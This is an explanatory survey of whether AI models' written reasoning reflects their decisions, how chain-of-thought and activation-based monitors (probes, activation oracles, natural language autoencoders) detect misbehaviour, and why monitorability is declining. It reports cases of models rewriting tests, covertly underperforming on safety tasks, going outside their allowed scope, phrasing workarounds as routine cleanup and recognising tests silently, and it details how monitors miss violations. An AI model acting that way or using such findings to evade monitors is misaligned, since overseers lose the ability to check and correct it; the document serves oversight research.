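Vision-language-action models for robots and cars take in camera images, often write a sentence or more about the scene, and output a path to follow, so their written reasoning has to match a movement. Many researchers treat that text as an account of the decision. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and found that 21.7 percent relied on the text as an explanation of the model's computation, including 14 of the 37 papers on autonomous systems.

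Driving models often use one component to write the reason and another to steer. In Alpamayo, a family of driving models, a language model writes a one-sentence reason and a separate component generates the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, notes that in some designs the text and the path both come from the same visual features, and the path does not explicitly depend on the text. In such a design, the text could describe the scene sensibly without affecting the steering.

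In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained driving models with and without various kinds of information. Removing the chain of thought barely changed the models' planning scores, but removing data about the car's own motion and its route lowered them sharply. This shows that the models could learn to plan without written reasoning, though a model that learns to write reasons might still use them.

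To test that, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the text of four finished driving models and left the images alone. They might change "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" so that the truck was on the left and the car should nudge right. Because a model may react to any new wording, they also had it drive from a paraphrase with the same meaning. If D measures the distance between two paths, the effect of meaning is

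Δ = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original).

If reversing the advice moved the path by 50 centimetres and paraphrasing it moved the path by 30, only 20 centimetres would be due to the change in meaning. Manalu and colleagues found that changing the meaning moved the path much less than blanking the cameras did, across different models and benchmarks.

In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), researchers gave two driving models, Alpamayo-1.5 and OpenREAD, contradictory reasons for the same scene, including instructions to brake hard, turn and accelerate aggressively. Each model planned nearly the same path whichever reasons it was given, as long as it had either its camera images or a record of the car's recent motion. Without the images, OpenREAD responded slightly to the text, and Alpamayo-1.5 didn't respond at all.

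These edits show that the text has little influence when it conflicts with other evidence. They do not by themselves prove that the original reasons were wrong, because a car should ignore a false sentence about a truck it can see. Manalu and colleagues therefore also changed the scene. They erased the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a pedestrian, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. If the pedestrian was the reason for slowing down, both the text and the path should change. From both kinds of test, they conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving.

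An easier test is whether the movement matches the text. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines a robot's "faithfulness gap" as the mismatch between its written plan and the physical outcome of its actions, and proposes checking for it while the robot runs. Such a check could catch a robot that outputs "pick up the cup" and reaches for the plate. But it would pass a car that outputs "slowing for a pedestrian" and slows down, even if the car would have slowed anyway because it was already braking.

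Better driving doesn't guarantee better reasons. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of the driving model Alpamayo, one of which had received extra training through trial and error, on 200 scenes. The extra training often brought the path closer to a human driver's even when an annotator judged that the written reasoning had stayed the same or got worse.

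### Training models to explain themselves

Foutter and colleagues tried to improve the reasoning by rewarding it directly. They trained a critic, called Pinocchio, to check five links: between the camera image and the scene description, the description and the justification, the justification and the chosen manoeuvre, the manoeuvre and the path, and the justification and the path. A chain counts as consistent only if all five hold:

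F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅,

where each R is 1 if the link holds and 0 if it doesn't. In training, the critic estimates these values.

By their measure, this training made the reasoning 4 percent more faithful than an existing method of aligning text with actions did, and 18 percent more faithful than training on path accuracy alone did. The model also responded 1.6 times as well as a leading driving model to edited scenes with rare events. The second result is more informative because it covers how the model acts when its surroundings change, as well as how well its sentences fit together.

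Foutter and colleagues prove that if a policy's action depends on its written steps in the way they define, a perfect critic will find every link consistent. The converse is false, because a model could write five consistent statements and compute the path without using any of them. The reward therefore removes some unfaithful explanations but does not guarantee that the remaining ones are faithful.

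Belinda Li proposes a more ambitious kind of training in the essay *Introspective Interpretability*. Researchers run interpretability experiments on a model, such as measuring which parts of a prompt affected its answer, and train the model to report the results. They can also train the model so that its behaviour comes to match its explanations. For example, if a medical model tends to adopt whatever diagnosis the user suggests, the first kind of training would teach it to report this. The second might teach it to state that it relies only on clinical symptoms, in the hope that it would then stop following the user's suggestions.

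Li reports early experiments in which models learned to explain their own computations better than other models learned to explain them. This held for three kinds of explanation, and the advantage was greatest when there was little training data. The result fits the idea that a model has some privileged access to its own workings. Li expects the benefit to extend well beyond those three tasks, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

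Training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so an explanation that was correct at the start of training may be false by the end, and researchers would have to repeat the experiments to update it. Many of the explanations are also too easy to guess. In "Paris is the capital of", anyone can guess that "Paris" and "capital" affect the next word more than "the" does, so a model could score well without using any information about its own computation.

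A harder problem is that different causes can fit the same behaviour. Suppose a language model replaces the loan classifier, and developers check its explanations only against its decisions on the bank's old files. The model could report that it relies on income and debt while using whether the applicant has a landline, and the explanation would still predict nearly every decision. Training would provide no signal to correct the explanation until someone included files of applicants who had a landline or sound finances, but not both.

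Choosing the targets from known faults has limits. Zaman and Srivastava warn that models rewarded for mentioning planted hints may learn to do so without becoming more open about unplanted influences. They raise this doubt about a method that trains models to admit exploiting flaws in their scoring, because the method's tests closely resemble its training data. Training against inconsistent explanations has also had only partial success. Barez and colleagues cite work by Tanneru and colleagues in which models often went back to plausible but inaccurate explanations when the problems became complex.

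## Does reading a model's written reasoning help a monitor catch misbehaviour?

A chain of thought can warn a monitor of misbehaviour even if it leaves out some of the causes of the model's behaviour. For example, a coding agent that can't get its program to pass the tests might write, "I'll change the tests so that they always pass." It might also be influenced by a hint in the prompt that it never mentions. That omission would make the chain unfaithful by Barez and colleagues' standard of completeness, but a monitor that reads the agent's plan to change the tests can still block the edit.

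Monitorability differs from faithfulness. Taylor and colleagues define an agent's monitorability as the extent to which a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable, which depends on the monitor as well as on the written reasoning. A chain of thought could correctly name every cause of an action, but in terms so technical that the monitor misses the line that reveals the misbehaviour.

A model's written reasoning is most useful to a monitor when the same action could be either innocent or misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, finds that for many severe kinds of misbehaviour, the actions alone are incriminating enough. Poor work on a safety research task is harder to judge because it could be an honest failure or deliberate underperformance.

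In UK AISI's simulated security tests, Astra often asked the user for permission to do something risky, and it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. A monitor that saw only its actions could not tell whether Astra had mistaken those messages for approval. In some runs, Astra's chain of thought showed that it had recognised them as automated.

### Why hard tasks should leave written traces

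*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by researchers from several laboratories, gives a structural reason to expect useful evidence in a model's written reasoning. Most language models are transformers, in which activations pass through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use results from the layers below it, at the current and earlier token positions, but not from the layers above. A result computed near the top can therefore reach the lower layers only if the model outputs it as a token, which the next forward pass reads.

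This limits how many steps a model can take in sequence without writing. In a network with L layers, no silent calculation can be more than L layer-steps long. If the model writes n tokens first, the limit rises to about

(n + 1) × L.

A model with 100 layers can perform at most 100 dependent steps if it answers immediately, and about 50,100 if it first writes 500 tokens. Many people can multiply 17 by 24 in their heads but need paper to multiply two nine-digit numbers. Similarly, a model needs written working when a task takes enough dependent steps. If carrying out a harmful plan takes that many, some of the working has to pass through text that a monitor can read.

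*Chain of Thought Monitorability* distinguishes this necessity from a model's propensity to write out reasoning that it could have done silently. Both help a monitor, but training can change the propensity, whereas the limit on silent steps comes from the architecture.

The necessity argument does not cover misbehaviour that takes little reasoning, such as deleting a file or doing a job badly. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI examined chains of thought from sessions where Astra underperformed and found no obvious decision to underperform in most of them.

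The argument also doesn't guarantee that the text will be readable, since a model could in principle reason in a private code. But OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside ordinary text about something else, so for now the text seems to remain informative when a task is hard enough to require written reasoning.

### Measuring what a monitor can detect

OpenAI researchers tested how much the reasoning helps in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025). A model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. The researchers know the right answer and compare the monitor's answer with it. Their tests are of three types:

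- Intervention: the researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the model's answer.
- Process: the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome property: the researchers can measure some property of the result, such as whether a coding agent cheated on its tests, and the monitor has to detect it.

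The intervention tests resemble the hint experiments of the previous section, but here a chain of thought can pass without mentioning the hint if the monitor infers from other signs that the hint mattered.

The score, g-mean², combines the monitor's two error rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of positive cases that the monitor identifies, and the true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of negative cases that it correctly passes. The geometric mean of the two is the square root of their product, so

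g-mean² = TPR × TNR = (1 − false-negative rate) × (1 − false-positive rate).

A perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that flags everything has a TNR of 0, so it scores 0, and so does one that flags nothing. Flagging at random by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The monitor in the earlier example of 100,000 actions would score 0.81 × 0.95, or about 0.77, even though only one in 63 of its flags was correct. A high g-mean² therefore shows that a monitor can tell good cases from bad ones, but not that people could handle its false alarms.

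OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) concludes that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and final outputs. It also reports that longer chains of reasoning were generally easier to monitor.

They then looked at weak monitors overseeing stronger agents, because a developer's newest model may have no equal to review it. A weak monitor did better when it used more computation on each judgement. Access to the agent's chain of thought raised its score and increased its gain from the extra computation. Reading how a model produced its work can evidently help a monitor judge that work even if the monitor could not have produced it, which is a more hopeful result than Bainbridge's "impossible task".

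### Forty minutes of silent mathematics

The necessity argument applies only to tasks that the model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and in 2026 the range of those tasks shrank. UK AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working, and measured difficulty by estimating how long a strong competition mathematics student would take. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

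A separate estimate supports a large jump. The time horizon in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* is how long people need for tasks that the model gets right half the time without a chain of thought. The paper puts Astra's time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, leaving few hard enough to show where it starts to fail. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that models would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade, but Astra came out in September 2026.

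The time a student takes to solve a problem is an imperfect measure of how much silent reasoning a model needs to solve it. A student may spend half an hour looking for a trick that the model remembers from its training data, so the model needs few steps in a row. But *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that Astra was much better on tasks that do need many dependent steps, such as following a series of look-ups in which each result determines where to look next, so better memory is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

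A model forbidden to write a chain of thought could still put intermediate results in its commands or final answer, where a monitor of actions would see them. This does not fully explain what Astra can do without written reasoning. OpenAI reports that the range of such tasks also grew greatly among those that leave no room for intermediate results, such as tasks that require an immediate number.

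The necessity argument still holds given these measurements, but it applies only to harder tasks than before. An earlier model would probably have needed written steps to work out a plan that takes a capable person ten minutes, whereas Astra may be able to do so without writing. However, the estimates come from puzzles and mathematics, and nobody has shown that a plan to misuse a company's computers would be equally easy to form without writing.

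### Astra under ordinary conditions

OpenAI applied Guan and colleagues' tests to Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without giving either model a reason to hide anything. GPT-5.6 Sol monitored both models. Along with the task, it received the chain of thought, the actions and outputs, or both.

| What the monitor saw | Astra's score compared with Sol's | What OpenAI found behind it |
|---|---|---|
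| Chain of thought only | Lower at most chain lengths | Shorter chains that often leave out or weaken the evidence |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher | Sometimes more open answers, sometimes the monitor's mistakes about Sol |
| Everything | Lower at most output lengths | OpenAI gives no separate cause |

Across the tests as a whole, monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, though the advantage was smaller than the one OpenAI reported in 2025.

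Most of the decline came from Astra writing less and more often leaving its chain of thought empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared long chains of similar length, the gap between the models largely closed on several tests, including one in which a coding agent faces tasks it can't complete honestly. But a monitor can only use what the model writes, so comparing the models at equal effort settings is closer to real use. At medium effort, Astra wrote much shorter chains than Sol and scored lower on almost every test.

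Astra remained harder to monitor on two tests, even when its chains of thought were long. One test concerned destructive actions. In the other, adding a patient's opinion to a health question shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of that opinion. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly explained their choices without mentioning something that had influenced them.

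Astra's final answers to the same health questions acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, which helped the monitor that saw only outputs. OpenAI also found this gain in openness on GPQA Encoded, a test built on difficult science questions. A model's answer can therefore be more informative than its chain of thought, and a monitor that reads only the chain of thought may miss an admission in the answer.

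Two other improvements in the action-only scores mean less. On a test of whether the agent asks for confirmation, Sol scored lower largely because the monitor missed two cases. OpenAI attributes the misses to long chains that confused the monitor about whether approval had come before the action. On the impossible coding tasks, the monitor wrongly suspected Sol in some runs that the grader had cleared, because Sol had tried suspicious shortcuts and then undone them, or had considered tricks it did not use. A full account of a model's work can include false starts that a monitor mistakes for misconduct.

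Astra's wording caused the opposite problem. It often described a workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol tended to say outright that the same workaround bypassed a constraint. OpenAI does not consider this proof of deliberate concealment, and attributes most of the gap on this test to where the monitor drew the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. But the example shows that a monitor can read an accurate description of what a model did and still accept the behaviour too readily.

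### Why the written evidence is shrinking

Part of the explanation is that a more capable model needs to write out fewer steps. A student who has mastered algebra skips lines that a beginner writes out, without meaning to hide them from the teacher. OpenAI concluded in September that Astra needed to put its reasoning into words less and was also less inclined to do so.

In November, OpenAI published a broader study of how models changed during training, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. According to Инк, a Russian business magazine, the study found that models increasingly solve hard problems without recording detailed intermediate steps. The study links this loss of transparency to growing capability, architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power.

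The role of architecture is disputed. In September, news reports claimed that Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. If a model repeats its L layers r times, the maximum number of sequential steps it can take without writing anything rises from L to r × L. For example, 100 layers repeated four times would allow 400 steps. This weakens the argument that models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks.

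Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

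Models can also reveal less in their reasoning when trained or prompted to. OpenAI was quite confident in September that architecture did not explain Astra's greater ability to do this. That conclusion doesn't contradict the November study, because how well a model can control its text on request is different from how much it writes without being asked. According to Инк, models with more control were not always better at avoiding detection, so the study treats such control as an indirect sign of risk, not as evidence of deceit.

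Training pressure on the text is the most avoidable cause. If a developer penalises chains of thought that mention cheating, a model may learn to leave out the mention and still cheat. OpenAI says it aims not to put strong pressure of this kind on its models' reasoning, and in September it was fairly confident that no significant direct pressure had affected Astra. Guan and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning (training by reward) did not materially reduce monitorability in the models of that time. Neither statement rules out indirect effects. For instance, rewarding a model for reaching correct answers with little computation could shorten its chains even if no one grades their content.

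Developers can recover some of the lost evidence by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. Guan and colleagues compared such a model with a larger one that reasons briefly and performs equally well. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computation overall. A company that handles millions of requests would have to pay for that extra computation on each one, and its customers would probably wait longer for answers.

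The trend extends beyond OpenAI. 凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.

### When reasoning made the monitor worse

The evidence so far suggests that a model's written reasoning helps monitors to varying degrees, and that the benefit is shrinking. In the UK AISI exercise mentioned at the start, the reasoning made monitoring worse, as GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 percent of GPT-6 Astra's violations without the full chain of thought and 51 percent with it.

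The result comes from one monitor and one policy in a single simulation, which Exame notes involved no real systems. The precision of the estimate depends heavily on the number of records, which OpenAI has not published. If the monitor had judged 100 violations under each condition, and the two sets of judgements were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for the increase would run from about 20 to 44 percentage points. With 20 violations, it would run from about 4 to 60. In either case, the reasoning probably made this monitor miss more violations, but with the smaller sample the effect could be slight or very large.

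Exame gives only the false-negative rates, so seeing the reasoning may have made the monitor more lenient without making it worse at telling good records from bad. Suppose that it wrongly flagged 40 percent of the acceptable records when it saw only actions, and 1 percent when it also saw the reasoning. Its g-mean² would be about 0.49 in both cases (0.81 × 0.60 and 0.49 × 0.99). Missing half of the violations would still be unacceptable for a monitor meant to catch rare and serious ones, but a developer might be able to correct this by instructing the monitor to flag more readily.

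UK AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, so their failures may be correlated. Suppose a policy faces 1,000 situations in which it could break a rule. It recognises the problem in 900 of them and holds back, but breaks the rule in the other 100 because it sees nothing wrong. A monitor that also recognises 90 percent of such problems, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the policy's, would catch about 90 of the 100 violations. A monitor with exactly the same judgement as the policy would catch none. If a developer tested both monitors on all 1,000 situations, they would look equally good.

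Real models fall between these extremes. In Fleming and Daw's account of human confidence, likewise, a second signal helps only if its errors differ from those of the first.

If a shared blind spot explains why reading the reasoning made monitoring worse, it must concern the arguments themselves, because the two models came from the same family whether or not the monitor read the reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra may be especially likely to accept the kind of justification that GPT-6 Astra writes, perhaps because similar training gave both models similar standards for a good reason. But OpenAI's own tests also used a monitor from the same family, and reading the reasoning helped on average in those tests.

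Astra sometimes breaks rules it has noticed. In a selected set of runs from the UK AISI tests described in OpenAI's system card, the model considered what was in scope every time and still often went outside it. A monitor that shared the policy's understanding of the rules should have been able to recognise many such violations.

A plausible explanation may mislead any monitor, whatever its model family. A monitor that sees only that an agent has changed an access setting may routinely flag the change. If the record also contains three paragraphs on why the task required it, the monitor has to decide whether the explanation is good enough. The length of the reasoning could also cause some of the errors, as it did when Sol's long chains confused the monitor about the order of events.

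Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same records to monitors from several companies. If only OpenAI's models got worse when they read the reasoning, that would suggest shared blind spots. If all the monitors got worse, persuasion or length would be the more likely cause. OpenAI temporarily asked UK AISI to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI models, which prevented this comparison. Replacing the chain with neutral text of the same length would show how much of the effect came from length alone.

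Until someone runs such tests, a developer can limit the damage by running two monitors, one that sees only actions and one that sees everything, and investigating whatever either flags. The pair can't miss more violations than the action-only monitor would alone, and that monitor missed 19 percent in the UK AISI exercise. But if each monitor wrongly flagged 5 percent of 99,900 acceptable actions, with no overlap, reviewers would have to read 9,990 false alarms instead of 4,995.

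## What can a monitor read from a policy's internal activations?

If a model writes down less of its reasoning, a monitor can read its activations instead. The Jacobian lens converts them into a ranked list of words. A probe scores them for only one property that a developer chose in advance, such as whether a request seeks help with a cyberattack.

### From labelled examples to an alarm

To build the simplest kind of probe, a linear one, a developer would:

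1. Collect requests and label each one 1 (attack) or 0 (harmless).
2. Run the model on every request and save its activations h at one layer, typically thousands of numbers.
3. Find the weights w and the constant b that bring score = sigmoid(w·h + b) closest to the labels. Here w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.
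4. Score a separate set of labelled requests and choose a threshold, for instance the score that only 1 percent of the harmless ones exceed.
5. In use, raise an alarm whenever a new request scores above the threshold.

Suppose there were only two activations, with weights 2 and −1 and b = −1. Activations of 1.5 and 0.5 would give 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and therefore a score of 0.82. Training changes only w and b, so the model behaves exactly as before.

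Probes add little computation because the model has to compute h anyway to answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small second model, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

Each token in a long request has its own activations, and a probe's performance depends heavily on how it combines them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, in which a request for help with an attack might appear among whole code repositories.

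| How the probe combines tokens | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest-scoring single tokens | 0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

If a probe's scores are averaged over a 900,000-token prompt, fifty suspicious tokens barely change the result. Using the maximum score catches them, but it also causes more false alarms, because any one token in a harmless prompt might look suspicious. Scoring short windows of tokens avoids most of both problems. Training an attention-based probe on long prompts also worked, but at 22 times the training cost.

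### What probes catch

Researchers often summarise a probe with its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the low false-positive rates that monitors need. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 percent of the bad runs at a 2 percent false-positive rate, but only 18.9 percent at a 1 percent rate. The probe read the activations of a different model as it processed the agents' transcripts, so activations from a model other than the agent can be informative too.

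In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, their best probe on Llama 3.3 70B caught 43 percent of these conversations, while the best language-model monitor caught 55 percent. The probe used about a millionth of the computation. However, it identifies situations that deserve attention, not misbehaviour by the model.

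Deception is closer to what a monitor of the policy itself needs to detect. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models argue for right and wrong answers to factual questions. Their probes for deception did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70 to 80 percent accuracy on models with more than 7 billion, and exceeded 90 percent on versions trained to reason.

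In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, on agents that work through many steps with software tools. They trained probes on up to 153,000 conversations, about half of which contained a false statement. They then gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, also told them to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and wrote in the answer themselves, once as "No" and once as "Yes". They used the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers as the alarm.

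On the largest Qwen3.5 model, the best probe AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language-model monitor that saw only the agent's actions. The gap was much wider at a 1 percent false-positive rate, where one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the side task began than a Kimi K3 monitor did.

That comparison favours the probe in some ways. The agent's activations could reflect the instruction that assigned the side task, which the other monitors could not read. Still, the probe could not succeed just by detecting the instruction, because the steps before the agent began the side task counted as acceptable. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set each threshold on the same steps they tested on, so the false-positive rate could be higher in new settings.

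### A hundred harmful actions in a million

Suppose a policy takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A probe detects 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about one alarm in 106 is genuine.

A slower reviewer, human or machine, could then examine only the flagged actions. Suppose that, in tests on ordinary actions, this reviewer recognises 80 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the acceptable ones. If its errors are unrelated to the probe's, 76 true alarms and about 500 false ones remain.

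The flagged actions are not ordinary, however. An engineer testing her own company's defences may look like an attacker to the probe and the reviewer alike. The result therefore depends on how many of the probe's false alarms also fool the reviewer:

| False alarms that also fool the reviewer | True alarms left | False alarms left | Share that is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (unrelated errors) | 76 | 500 | 1 in 8 |
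| 50% | 76 | 5,000 | 1 in 67 |
| 100% | 76 | 9,999 | 1 in 133 |

In the last case the reviewer makes the results worse, because it discards 19 genuine alarms and no false ones. A developer therefore has to measure the reviewer's error rate on actions the probe flagged. To find the five harmful actions the probe missed, the developer still needs a random sample of unflagged actions, like OpenAI's.

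There is some evidence that probes and language-model monitors make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues found that combining the two improved results even when the language model was the weaker monitor. At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues compared how several classifiers ranked the same attempts to extract dangerous information from Claude. The probe and a language-model classifier agreed less than two language-model classifiers did, although all of them were trained on similar data. The attempts were designed to be harmful, so the comparison gives more information about whether classifiers miss the same attacks than about whether they raise the same false alarms.

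Anthropic's system uses both signals. A probe follows every exchange as Claude writes and passes suspicious ones to a classifier, and the final score is

0.55 × (probe's score) + 0.45 × (classifier's score),

using the scores before the sigmoid. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ended on 1 January 2026, the probe passed on about 5.5 percent of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. People paid to find weaknesses spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one serious vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts.

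Google DeepMind has deployed probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. In the experiments behind them, Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones, about 8 percent, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than the probe or Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of sending everything to Flash, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. The systems at both companies check whether a request or answer is acceptable, but not why the model gave that answer.

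### Turning activations into sentences

A probe can answer only the question its developer trained it on. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in words. Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs by training copies of the target models on about a million examples. The activations go into the oracle's prompt at reserved positions, as if they were words. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 GPU-hours, on a newer type of GPU, for a 70-billion-parameter one.

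A researcher can then ask the oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked this question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, because an oracle may favour whichever option it reads last.

An oracle's correct answer may still be uninformative. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. Answers can also be too generic to check, as were about half of the free-text answers in a test of oracles for Qwen3 cited in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026). A question may also suggest its answer, so an oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian might guess yes.

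Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which the company published in May 2026, avoid the question altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to read. The verbalizer, V, receives an activation h and writes a few short passages, z, describing it. The reconstructor, R, receives only those passages and tries to produce the original activation. Training makes the average of

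‖h − R(z)‖²

as small as possible, where the bars measure the distance between the two lists of numbers. The reconstructor learns by ordinary error correction. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes.

The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean).

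A reconstructor that always output the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The reconstructors for Claude scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This goal doesn't require the passages to be true, or even readable. Two copies of one model could in principle use a private code. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the passages, shuffling them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

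The readable style comes from a stage before the main training, when both copies learned from summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at some point in a text. The verbalizer began by imitating these plausible guesses, so its plausible tone is not evidence that a passage is right.

The passages contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the rate of false claims about the input as "substantial", and it stayed roughly flat during training. One explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. An invented detail can survive training if it helps the reconstructor. For instance, naming the wrong king of the right dynasty may still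 bring the reconstruction closer to an activation that represents Korean history.

A monitor can check a claim about the text by rereading the text, but checking a claim about the model's reasoning requires other evidence. In one case, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The autoencoder's explanations suggested that the model had computed 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. The researchers then traced the computation by a separate method, which also showed that the earlier answer had more influence than the tool's.

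### Test recognition that Claude does not mention

The autoencoders' most important use so far has been to look for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens at random from each of Opus 4.6's responses, generated an explanation for each token, and counted the response as test-aware if any explanation indicated that the model recognised the test.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this happened in 16 percent of runs in a test of destructive coding, in which the model never voiced any suspicion. The figure was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1 percent on conversations from ordinary Claude users.

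No one can observe how the model interpreted the situation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measurements changed when that interpretation should have changed. Measured test awareness rose when they pushed the activations towards a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote test questions to resemble real requests. These results support using the method to compare tests, but a figure of 26 percent should not be read as the true rate. In the test about blackmailing an engineer, the explanations showed awareness less often than Opus 4.6 stated it openly, apparently because 50 tokens were too few to include the relevant part of a long response.

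The percentages also don't show that recognising a test changed what Opus 4.6 did. The evidence for such an effect comes from Sonnet 4.5, which began to attempt blackmail when Gurnee and colleagues removed test-related concepts from its activations.

Autoencoders also take too much compute to run all the time, because they generate about 500 tokens per activation, so they are better suited to audits. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden motive and gave an AI investigator various tools to uncover it. Without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded in only 12 to 15 percent of attempts with autoencoders, and in less than 3 percent without them.

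### Information the policy has but does not use

All these tools detect what is present in the activations, but the policy may not act on it, as Gurnee and colleagues found when they swapped "Spanish" for "French". Suppose a bank replaces its loan classifier with a large neural network that receives each applicant's full file. A probe might read the applicant's age from the activations almost perfectly because the age was in the file and the early layers passed it along, even if age had no effect on the network's decisions.

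Causal intervention tests for use. A researcher changes the activations and checks whether the action changes. To remove what a linear probe reads, she can subtract the part of h that lies along w:

h_new = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w.

Now w·h_new is 0, so the probe gives every applicant the same score. If this edit changes the loan decisions more than an equally large edit in a random direction does, the network was probably using something along w.

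If removing a direction from a network's activations doesn't change its decisions, the network may have another copy of the information. Boxo and colleagues removed the direction their probe used to detect deception, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this. They found about 20 usable directions in one 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in two larger ones, so removing a single direction from such a model would give only weak evidence about whether it uses the information.

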